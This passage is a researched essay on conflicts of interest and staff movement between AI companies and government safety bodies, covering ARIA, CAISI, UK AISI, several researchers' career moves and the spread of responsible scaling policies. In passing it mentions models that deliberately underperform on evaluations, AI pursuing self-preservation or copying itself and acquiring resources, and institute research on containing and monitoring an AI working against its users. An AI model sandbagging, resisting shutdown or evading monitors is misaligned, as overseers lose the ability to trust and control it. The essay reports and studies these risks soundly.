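On the day of the announcement, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the department six questions, which the committee published as *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked what criteria officials had used, whether they had considered how the arrangement would look, and whether they would publish their assessment. He also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies.

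McDonald answered some of this in his 18 September letter replying to Onwurah. He gave the dates, the code that officials had applied and an outline of the August safeguards. He did not attach the assessment or describe any conflict that would be too serious for recusal to resolve. He said he had asked officials to consider how the department could handle conflicts better.

At the business secretary's request, Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The department added safeguards for those two months:

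- He would stay out of any decision, including on funding, that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- He would not use the chair to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- He would consider whether Anthropic's public positions clashed with his duties, and raise any concerns early.
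- ARIA would report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

Several of these measures depended on Clifford's own judgement, since he was often best placed to notice that a decision about the AI sector might help Anthropic. The ban on partnerships did not, but it restricted ARIA. If a partnership with Anthropic had been the best use of public money that autumn, ARIA would have had to wait because of its chair's other job.

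The conflict was the same on 6 September as in August, but by then MPs and the public knew about it, so politics explains the timing of the resignation better than any new finding does. The MPs' position was still consistent with the code, which covers perceived conflicts. Officials had tried to judge in private how the arrangement would look, but they could have consulted the two committee chairs in confidence before the announcement. Clifford said that his first full term had ended in August, so the government also had a natural opportunity to appoint someone else.

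Clifford's resignation ended his power over ARIA's spending, but he kept the knowledge he had gained in government. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told The Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Most of Clifford's knowledge of ministers' thinking probably came from advising the prime minister, a role he had left about a year earlier, so he would have taken it to Anthropic even if he had stayed on as ARIA's chair. Only a cooling-off period covering his advisory work could have delayed that.

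### What Paul Christiano can still advise on

On 9 September, two days after Clifford's announcement, the OpenAI Foundation named Christiano to its board. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit business. He kept his post as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote to the announcement of his appointment, he would recuse himself at CAISI from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

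Some news reports described his roles differently. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* listed him on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business, while Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The foundation's announcement is the better source for the seats the foundation gave him, and it lists CAISI as his current government post.

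At CAISI, Christiano designed and ran the government's tests of leading models and assessed their risks to national security, Financial News reports.

American law treats the interests of any organisation an official directs as the official's own. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's business, so Christiano could commit a crime if he advised CAISI, without a waiver, on a test that might change the value of that stake. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none. That answers the suspicion that he might profit himself, but he would still need a waiver to advise on such a test.

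The law might have let him keep testing other companies' models. But a damaging report on Claude could send customers to OpenAI, and lawyers could argue over whether that effect is direct and predictable. A director of OpenAI's foundation who tested OpenAI's competitors would also struggle to persuade them that the tests were fair. Recusal from all evaluations avoids both problems, but it is a serious loss to CAISI.

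According to NDTV, CAISI develops technical standards, tests advanced models and assesses cybersecurity risks. Christiano can no longer take part in the tests, but it is unclear whether he can work on standards. A matter that affects only a small, identifiable group can fall under the law even if it names none of them. Very few companies build frontier models, so a standard written for them would affect OpenAI almost as directly as a test would.

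He can more safely advise on general science, such as how an evaluator can tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly, or what skills CAISI should hire for. But this advice would be most useful to the people running the evaluations, and he would have to stop when they asked how to apply it to a particular model.

The breadth of a recusal makes a large difference. In this invented example, an adviser works 100 days a year.

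| Work | Days a year | OpenAI matters only | OpenAI matters and all tests | Standards for frontier developers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing OpenAI's models | 10 | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Testing other companies' models | 40 | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| OpenAI's testing agreement | 5 | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Other companies' agreements | 15 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
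| Standards for frontier developers | 20 | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| General research | 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Days left** | | **85** | **45** | **25** |

The published terms match the column that leaves him 45 days, but CAISI's lawyers could read "OpenAI-related matters" broadly enough to leave him closer to 25. The lost days would also be the ones when he was hardest to replace.

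CAISI's loss could still benefit safety, because the Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to stop a model's release and CAISI does not. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, quoted in the discussion of Christiano's statement, gives the committee authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model. According to Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had. One of its members was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

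If the committee would use this power, a day of Christiano's time may do more good there than at CAISI. Some participants in the discussion doubted that it would, and one warned that the company could ignore its own governance. OpenAI's directors also had formal power in November 2023, but the chief executive they dismissed was back within days.

Recusal limits what Christiano does at CAISI, but he has worked on government evaluations of other companies' models and may know about weaknesses that the companies never published. Federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets. But the recusal the foundation announced applies only to his government work, and Anthropic or Google might reasonably want a matching promise that he will stay out of OpenAI's discussions about them. The companies hand over their models voluntarily, so CAISI has good reason to get that promise for them.

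A law about financial interests can easily miss a recruit's promise not to criticise a former employer. In the discussion, a commenter asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021. The commenter said it required former staff not to criticise the company and put the value of their shares at risk if they did. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had not discussed it publicly, though he disagreed with the legal and practical analysis that the commenter cited. He owned no OpenAI shares when he entered government, so the company could not have used them to pressure him there. Government disclosure forms should still ask testers about such promises, because other recruits may have shares to lose.

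Another critic objected to Christiano's appointment itself, arguing that AI companies had captured the AI safety movement and that a director of OpenAI's foundation would be less willing to speak frankly about them. Someone else replied that a few thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay independent. Recusal from government work could not resolve the critic's objection, which is about what Christiano may stop saying outside government.

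He had handled a similar conflict differently in 2024, when he gave up his seat on Anthropic's Trust to join the government. Anthropic lost one of its overseers, but he was free to test its models as well as other companies'. In 2026 he kept both posts and did not work on the government's tests. His company roles were similar, since both involved oversight and came without shares. The difference in his government roles may explain the change, because an institute can more easily manage without an adviser's work on tests than without its head of AI safety's.

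### Collin Burns, Chris Fall and the directorship of CAISI

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of his work was on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He reportedly held the post for four days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

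The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to go in another direction. The article originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records the change.

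In both accounts, the government picked Burns and then changed its mind. They differ on whether he had started the job, but that has little bearing on why the government reversed its decision. The department did not say it was avoiding a conflict of interest. It praised Fall's scientific leadership, but officials already knew both men's qualifications when they chose Burns.

The government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model available to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. According to the Post, the government nevertheless rejected a former Anthropic researcher who could have helped to test the company's technology.

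Burns's recent employment was still a difficulty. He would in any case have had to sell any Anthropic shares or stay out of decisions that affected them. The impartiality regulation would normally have barred him from specific matters involving Anthropic for a year after he left the company. As CAISI's director, he would then have been unable to supervise tests of some of the world's most capable models. A deputy could have taken over that work, or the department could have authorised Burns to take part. Choosing someone else was also defensible, but that decision should have come before the job offer.

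Fall had no such conflict. He resigned on 20 July, after three months, and Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In April the department had introduced Fall as CAISI's "next Director" without saying in its published statement that the appointment was temporary.

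CAISI lost influence while Fall was in charge. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test results, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. In July the White House started a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies, and CAISI was not among the participants, according to NDTV.

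Burns might not have done better, since the White House might have sidelined CAISI sooner under a director it distrusted. But CAISI also lacked a secure place in the government under Fall, who had no history at an AI company. Fall's short tenure is therefore poor evidence that excluding former company staff makes a testing institute more independent.

### The costs of recusal and exclusion

| | Clifford | Christiano | Burns |
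|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Chair of ARIA | Senior adviser at CAISI | Director of CAISI, or about to be |
| Tie to a company | Current job at Anthropic | Current seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Past jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| First decision | Recusal | Recusal | Appointment |
| Outcome | Resignation after MPs objected | Stayed, with no part in model tests | Removed or replaced within days |
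| Main cost to the public body | Its founding chair | Help with testing from one of its leading experts | A director who knew two of the tested companies from inside |

Recusal disrupts an official's work least when the conflict touches only a small part of it. A civil servant who owns shares in one of 500 local building firms can stand aside from that firm's contracts and still do almost all of their job. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and a decision about one often affects the others. An official with a conflict involving one developer therefore has to stand aside from many decisions, and the government loses the use of the knowledge of companies and models for which it hired them.

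Excluding someone removes the need to monitor them, but the government loses all the work they could have done. An institute that refused all former company staff would lose their tacit knowledge. It would also lose advice that raised no conflict, such as Burns's views on testing Chinese models he had no connection to. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody sees the faults an absent expert would have found.

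Seniority should affect the choice. A specialist can stay out of one company's tests while a colleague does them. A director or chair sets priorities, allocates money and speaks for the whole organisation, so recusal leaves it without its leader on some decisions, and staff may still try to guess what that person wants. The argument for excluding someone with a serious conflict is therefore stronger for the jobs that Clifford and Burns held than for Christiano's. It is also stronger when the tie is current than when it is past.

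By that standard, Clifford's position at ARIA was harder to defend than Burns's at CAISI, because Clifford was going to work for Anthropic while chairing a public body that bought its services, whereas Burns had left the company. Yet British officials initially approved Clifford's arrangement, while the American government dropped Burns within days. Differences in the laws, the posts and the two governments' relations with Anthropic each explain part of the contrast. The company was expanding in Britain and had just signed a $45 billion computing deal with a British firm, but it was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

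Politics can both cause and correct bad decisions. MPs noticed a problem at ARIA that officials had underestimated, and they had to explain their reasons in published letters that the government could answer. The White House gave no public reason for dropping Burns, so outsiders could not check whether his past work justified the decision or whether the same standard would apply to someone from OpenAI or Google.

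Governments could make these decisions more consistent by publishing the terms before someone takes up a post, including which work the person must avoid and who will do it instead. Officials would then have to check whether the person would have enough useful work left, and name someone else to run the tests that a person like Christiano no longer could. Publishing the terms would also help recruits. An Anthropic researcher considering a job at CAISI can look up the rules on shares and former employers but, after Burns's removal, cannot know whether following them will be enough to keep the job.

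## Interviews, surveys and first-person accounts

People who changed jobs can explain why they moved and what pressure they felt afterwards, which personnel papers and recusal terms seldom show. Joe Carlsmith, who joined an AI company, and Geoffrey Irving, who left one for government, have each described both in detail. Researchers have also questioned policy experts who follow the companies' work in Washington and Brussels.

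### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI companies influence American policy. Kevin Wei held 17 anonymous interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten experts from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them based in Europe or Britain. Wei found them through lists of AI experts, web searches and referrals from the team's contacts, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models.

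Wei showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked what was missing and which channels mattered most in AI. Two co-authors then sorted the transcripts independently.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
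| Information management: controlling what officials find out | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, private regulators, public relations | 3 to 6 each |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

Staff movement therefore ranked seventh at best among the 15 channels, and the experts disagreed about it. Two said it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the officials who wrote them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either had ties to the industry or were likely to seek work there after government. The companies later hired former Biden officials, which fits the forecast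 that they would recruit from government, although there were still few rules to interpret at the time.

The experts' examples came mostly from politics. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Another recalled that Chuck Schumer's top aide had gone to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. None of the experts described a government tester who had come from a company, but UK AISI was only about three months old at the time.

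These counts measure how readily experts thought of a channel, which may differ from how much it changes policy. The channels also overlap. A former company researcher who helps decide what a government institute tests is an example of both staff movement and agenda-setting, but an interviewee might mention only agenda-setting. Discussing industry-funded technical staff in Congress, the former congressional staffer said that more expertise in an office sometimes makes it less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Critics of Horizon's fellows had feared nearly the opposite, that outside experts would push Congress towards licensing.

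The interviews support claims of cultural capture less than critics might expect. According to Wei and colleagues, no interviewee suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described among bank regulators, and most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Seven did worry about the influence of status. One thought politicians liked to be near "the cool tech CEO" and picked up executives' views as a result.

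Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose ethics committee approved the interviews. RAND has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Nothing suggests that the grants affected the answers, but the questions were only about industry, so an expert worried about a philanthropic funder had no obvious place to say so.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses news articles about major AI events instead of interviews. It identifies 249 instances of methods that companies use to capture regulation. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate, and breaking laws or contesting what they mean. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* adds that some cases involved revolving doors. Both studies therefore rank shaping debate above staff movement. But journalists can report a slogan more easily than an unspoken hope of a job, so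 both probably undercount influence through staff movement.

### Shared habits of thought, and the range of opinion

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community in 2024 by examining online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that these sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, a close study of a group's own practices.

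Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on AI risk, finds the community's forums, chooses a career with their help and goes to work on language models at a technology company, while still reading the forums in the evenings. When members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's ideas with them. Ahmed and colleagues also note that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk all coming to think alike.

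This is a plausible account of how job moves spread assumptions. But the study deliberately left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so it cannot show that people in AI safety are more conformist than people in other small fields. Economists and physicists also have their own jargon, prizes and reading lists. Forums and forecasts can also expose disagreement, since anyone can read them and see who was wrong.

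Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's problems by building its own institutions outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Anonymous review by strangers may be one of them. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a partial substitute in which researchers would publish their materials and the results of attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it.

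Surveys give some idea of how much people in the field disagree. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied (38%). One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and answers ranged from a few per cent to more than 90%. The answers would not have varied so much if respondents had simply copied one another's estimates. But the respondents had all chosen to work on the problem, so the whole range may still be too high.

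Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% replied, or 2,778 people. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. This suggests that concern about catastrophe is common well outside the AI safety community. However, the response rate was low, and if the people who did not reply were only half as likely to give such an answer, the 38% would fall to about 22% of everyone contacted.

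Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

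People in the AI safety community might conclude that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. A sceptic could reply that the people who read the arguments are those who already worry. As before, it is hard to separate selection from influence. All three surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field, and opinion may have shifted as models have improved.

### Joe Carlsmith's arguments for and against joining Anthropic

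Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants, such as how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. At the end of October 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, so it is probably more guarded than a private letter, though still franker than a press release.

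When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow AI companies to try.

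He joined anyway, because he thought companies could do useful things that outsiders could not, such as studying safety on the most advanced models and giving credible evidence of danger. He guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought it could be right to work for a harmful organisation if one's own work there did enough good. He believed his background suited the job of shaping an AI's character, but he had written about AI development "from a greater distance" for years and expected to learn a great deal.

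Carlsmith took several objections seriously:

- Anthropic may speed up a dangerous race, and its staff add to whatever it does.
- People who want to restrain AI companies may do so better from outside them.
- The company already employs a large share of the field's talent, which encourages groupthink and may make people less willing to criticise it.
- Employees may speak less freely, and their colleagues and shares may change what they think.
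- Hiring well-known safety researchers can make a company look more trustworthy than it is.

He offered no real answer to the third objection. He thought this job suited him better than the alternatives, and accepted that he was adding to the concentration.

Anthropic would have to approve anything he wrote about his work there, but he could publish on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would also keep the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some subtler social pressure, and said that if he ended up writing much less than he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

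He also expected his colleagues to affect his opinions. He planned to keep talking to people with other views, but would not promise never to move closer to Anthropic's, since he might learn that its staff were right about something. He had published his main views before he joined, so outsiders can compare them with his later writing more easily than they can for most people who make such moves.

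### Shares, colleagues and unnoticed bias

In the online discussion of the essay, one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking Anthropic shares when he might one day judge further training unsafe. He replied that the conflict was real, because shares can bias how someone reads the evidence and can also give a person who reads it correctly a selfish reason to do the wrong thing. Refusing the shares would help with both problems, but he also gave weight to charitable giving, financial security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to accept them for now and perhaps give them up later.

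Another Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. They had argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money, and could not recall thinking about their own shares while doing so. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed and named other pressures that seemed stronger: friends, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. Another participant thought that having all your colleagues believe something probably distorts judgement more than owning shares does, and that this applied to AI pessimists too.

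People can report the reasons they weighed and the pressures they noticed, but they can't reliably report a bias that makes one argument feel stronger than another, because it doesn't feel like a bribe or a threat. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers might sincerely have said that they judged every application on its merits. For the same reason, the employee's claim that friends matter more than shares is a guess, though it sounds honest.

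A better test would be to show the same anonymised safety results to staff with large shareholdings and staff with small ones, and ask both groups whether the model was safe to release. Even then, the people with the most shares would often be the earliest employees, who may have trusted the company more from the start.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Carlsmith had good reason to play down groupthink at the company he was about to join, but he listed it among the arguments against going.

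### Geoffrey Irving on joining and leaving UK AISI

Irving moved in the opposite direction, joining UK AISI in April 2024 after leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons: safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and too few technical people, especially senior ones, were working close to policy. He thought most people at the companies meant well but were under constant market pressure to choose speed over caution.

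He also described a more personal reason, which a career record would not show. Safety research inside a company can make AI safer while also helping the company advance faster. Irving thought the arguments for doing such work were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day", and he was relieved to work for an organisation devoted to safety. Neither of his essays discusses how the move affected his pay or whether he kept any shares, which readers would want to know about someone advising on tests of his former employers' models.

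One anecdote shows how a recruit can shape an institute's agenda. While deciding whether to join, Irving asked what he would work on, since other people were already testing models. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. After he joined, he worked mostly on safety cases for the risk that people lose control of an AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The institute gained an expert who could see work that others had missed, but it also let someone who had just come from two AI companies help decide what that work was.

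Before he accepted, he asked many people for advice. All but one favoured UK AISI, though most of them probably worked in AI safety too.

In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 when he was about to leave AISI, Irving said he had been wrong to think that leaving DeepMind meant giving up safety research. He had thought so because most of the research he valued needed a company's models and computing power. "This was a bad take!" he wrote, blaming his "AI lab blinders". He argued that some work does need a company's resources, and that people inside a company easily come to see that work as the important part. In his view, habit and "a dose of groupthink" then keep company safety teams within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

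Irving's account is the clearest first-hand evidence that working at a company can narrow what a safety researcher thinks is worth trying. He noticed the narrowing only after he had left, which suggests that interviews with current employees would tend to miss it. But one person's memory is weak evidence. Irving was about to start a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, so he had some interest in arguing that independent groups matter. His earlier essay also served to recruit staff, since it appeared on the institute's website and ended by inviting readers to apply.

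He and Carlsmith nonetheless agree that safety work inside companies is prone to groupthink. Their agreement is more persuasive than it would be if both had just left, because they made opposite choices and each had reason to defend his own.

Irving's skills seem to have been useful well beyond safety cases. In his first days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments companies would make at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. At first about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, but by the end he spread about 80% of it across most of the institute's research teams. When the institute began to study how to contain an AI system that might be working against its users, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers had to invent some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind, though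 Irving does not credit the institute with that change.

### Jacob Coxon and dissent inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, not on a safety team whose members would have a professional reason to stress the dangers. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that his main worry was AI that could improve its own abilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink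 their work.

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. People often suspect that AI staff try to raise their company's value by exaggerating how powerful the technology is, and he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from that. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but little evidence that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

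Coxon's resignation is evidence against the idea that employees of these companies become too loyal to criticise them, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they share assumptions. Coxon and Carlsmith both thought that companies were building something that could destroy humanity and did not know how to make it safe. Coxon left Anthropic because of this, while Carlsmith joined in the hope of helping. A critic who thinks the field exaggerates the threat of superintelligence and neglects bias or surveillance would still see them as sharing the same assumptions.

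Some people who stayed said similar things. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment work echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. A senior employee gives up less by making such a statement than by resigning, and a company can benefit from looking worried while carrying on as before.

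Mrinank Sharma's departure is harder to interpret. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. That could describe commercial pressure on safety decisions or something much more personal, so what he wrote is not enough to count his departure as a protest against a particular policy.

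Some staff oppose their leaders without leaving. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. Its founders created it partly to counter a network supported by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had announced more than $100 million in backing. The employees' donations averaged about $31,000 and are much stronger evidence of their views than survey answers would be, but seven people are a tiny, self-selected part of the company.

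In October, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described Brockman's decision to drop plans for a further $25 million as a sign of researchers' growing influence over their companies' political strategy. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to speak in public. Those researchers can criticise an employer at little risk because a rival would quickly hire them. A junior policy fellow whose next job depends on a few funders and think tanks is much less free to criticise them, and much less likely to describe the pressure in public.

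## Whether policies and model testing follow former employers

People can describe the pressure they felt at work, but they cannot reliably say whether it changed what their institutions did. If staff movement influences decisions, policies should spread between organisations that staff move between, and evaluators should be more lenient towards companies where their staff used to work. Either pattern would be weak evidence without a comparison, such as a company that adopted the same policy without hiring anyone from this network. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences even if that group has not captured the agency.

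### How if-then commitments spread

METR, a testing group then called ARC Evals, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that each developer state in advance which dangerous abilities its safeguards could handle. The developer would test its models for abilities beyond that limit and stop if it found any that its safeguards could not yet handle. One of METR's examples was a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would not release such a model, even to its own staff, unless it could prevent users from getting that help. If it could not prevent thieves from stealing the model, it would build no further models with such abilities until its security improved.

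METR allowed a developer to continue past its limits only if competitors were racing ahead and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and Karnofsky was married to its president. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, with four "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's page appeared, so it cannot have learned of the idea from that page. But METR had been consulting several parties in private, and Anthropic thanked METR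 for its help. This is the clearest case of people spreading the idea, though they did so by giving advice, not by changing jobs.

Christiano also had access to the British government, because the taskforce that became UK AISI had put him on its advisory board earlier that month. The science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech that METR cited. In October her department published guidance that listed responsible scaling first among safety practices for frontier AI. Jade Leung joined the government that month, too late to have introduced the idea, though officials could have read her papers before she joined.

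After September 2023, the idea could have spread through a published document alone. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. It rated models from low to critical in four areas, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and barred the release of any model that still rated above medium once safeguards were in place. Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, had come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not METR or Anthropic. But Christiano had run a team at OpenAI until 2021 and still had former colleagues there, so personal contact can't be ruled out. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, co-wrote the announcement. By then, anyone at DeepMind could have read three published versions of the idea.

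Days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu from China, none of which had obvious recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic or GovAI. Naver published its policy that summer and promised to reassess its most advanced models every three months. G42 published its policy in February 2025.

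| Step | Possible carrier | Would a document have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Christiano and others at METR | No, since METR had not yet published its proposal |
| British guidance, October 2023 | Christiano, as an adviser | Yes, by October |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | None obvious | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Dafoe | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Geoffrey Irving, who checked the technical wording | Yes for the idea, less clearly for the wording |
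| Naver and G42, 2024 to 2025 | None obvious | Yes |

The cases of Naver and G42 show that the idea could spread to a company without staff moving there. It may still have depended on staff moves to reach Seoul, because both companies signed a text that governments had presented to them, and people with ties to METR and the companies had advised one of those governments. South Korea also co-hosted the summit, which gave Naver and Samsung their own reasons to sign. Personal ties probably mattered most in the first few weeks and much less after that.

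Government institutes spread in a similar way. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something like one by October 2024. They traced the British, American and Japanese institutes to the process that led to the Bletchley summit. A government can copy an institution it learned about at a summit without hiring anyone from it.

Someone else might well have proposed if-then commitments. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and medical trials have long had rules for stopping early. METR and people close to it may have had more influence on which dangers the policies cover. METR's two worked examples were biological weapons and models that copy themselves and acquire resources, and most later policies also concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control. People with other backgrounds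 might have given fraud or discrimination the same prominence.

METR hoped from the start that staff would move to regulators. It wrote that companies' tested policies would later help regulators, who would have practices to copy "and people to hire". METR published this openly, and any regulator of a new industry needs people who have done the work, though a critic could call it a plan for placing friends in government. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited that passage a month later because readers had worried that it meant the opposite.

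### The computing-power threshold

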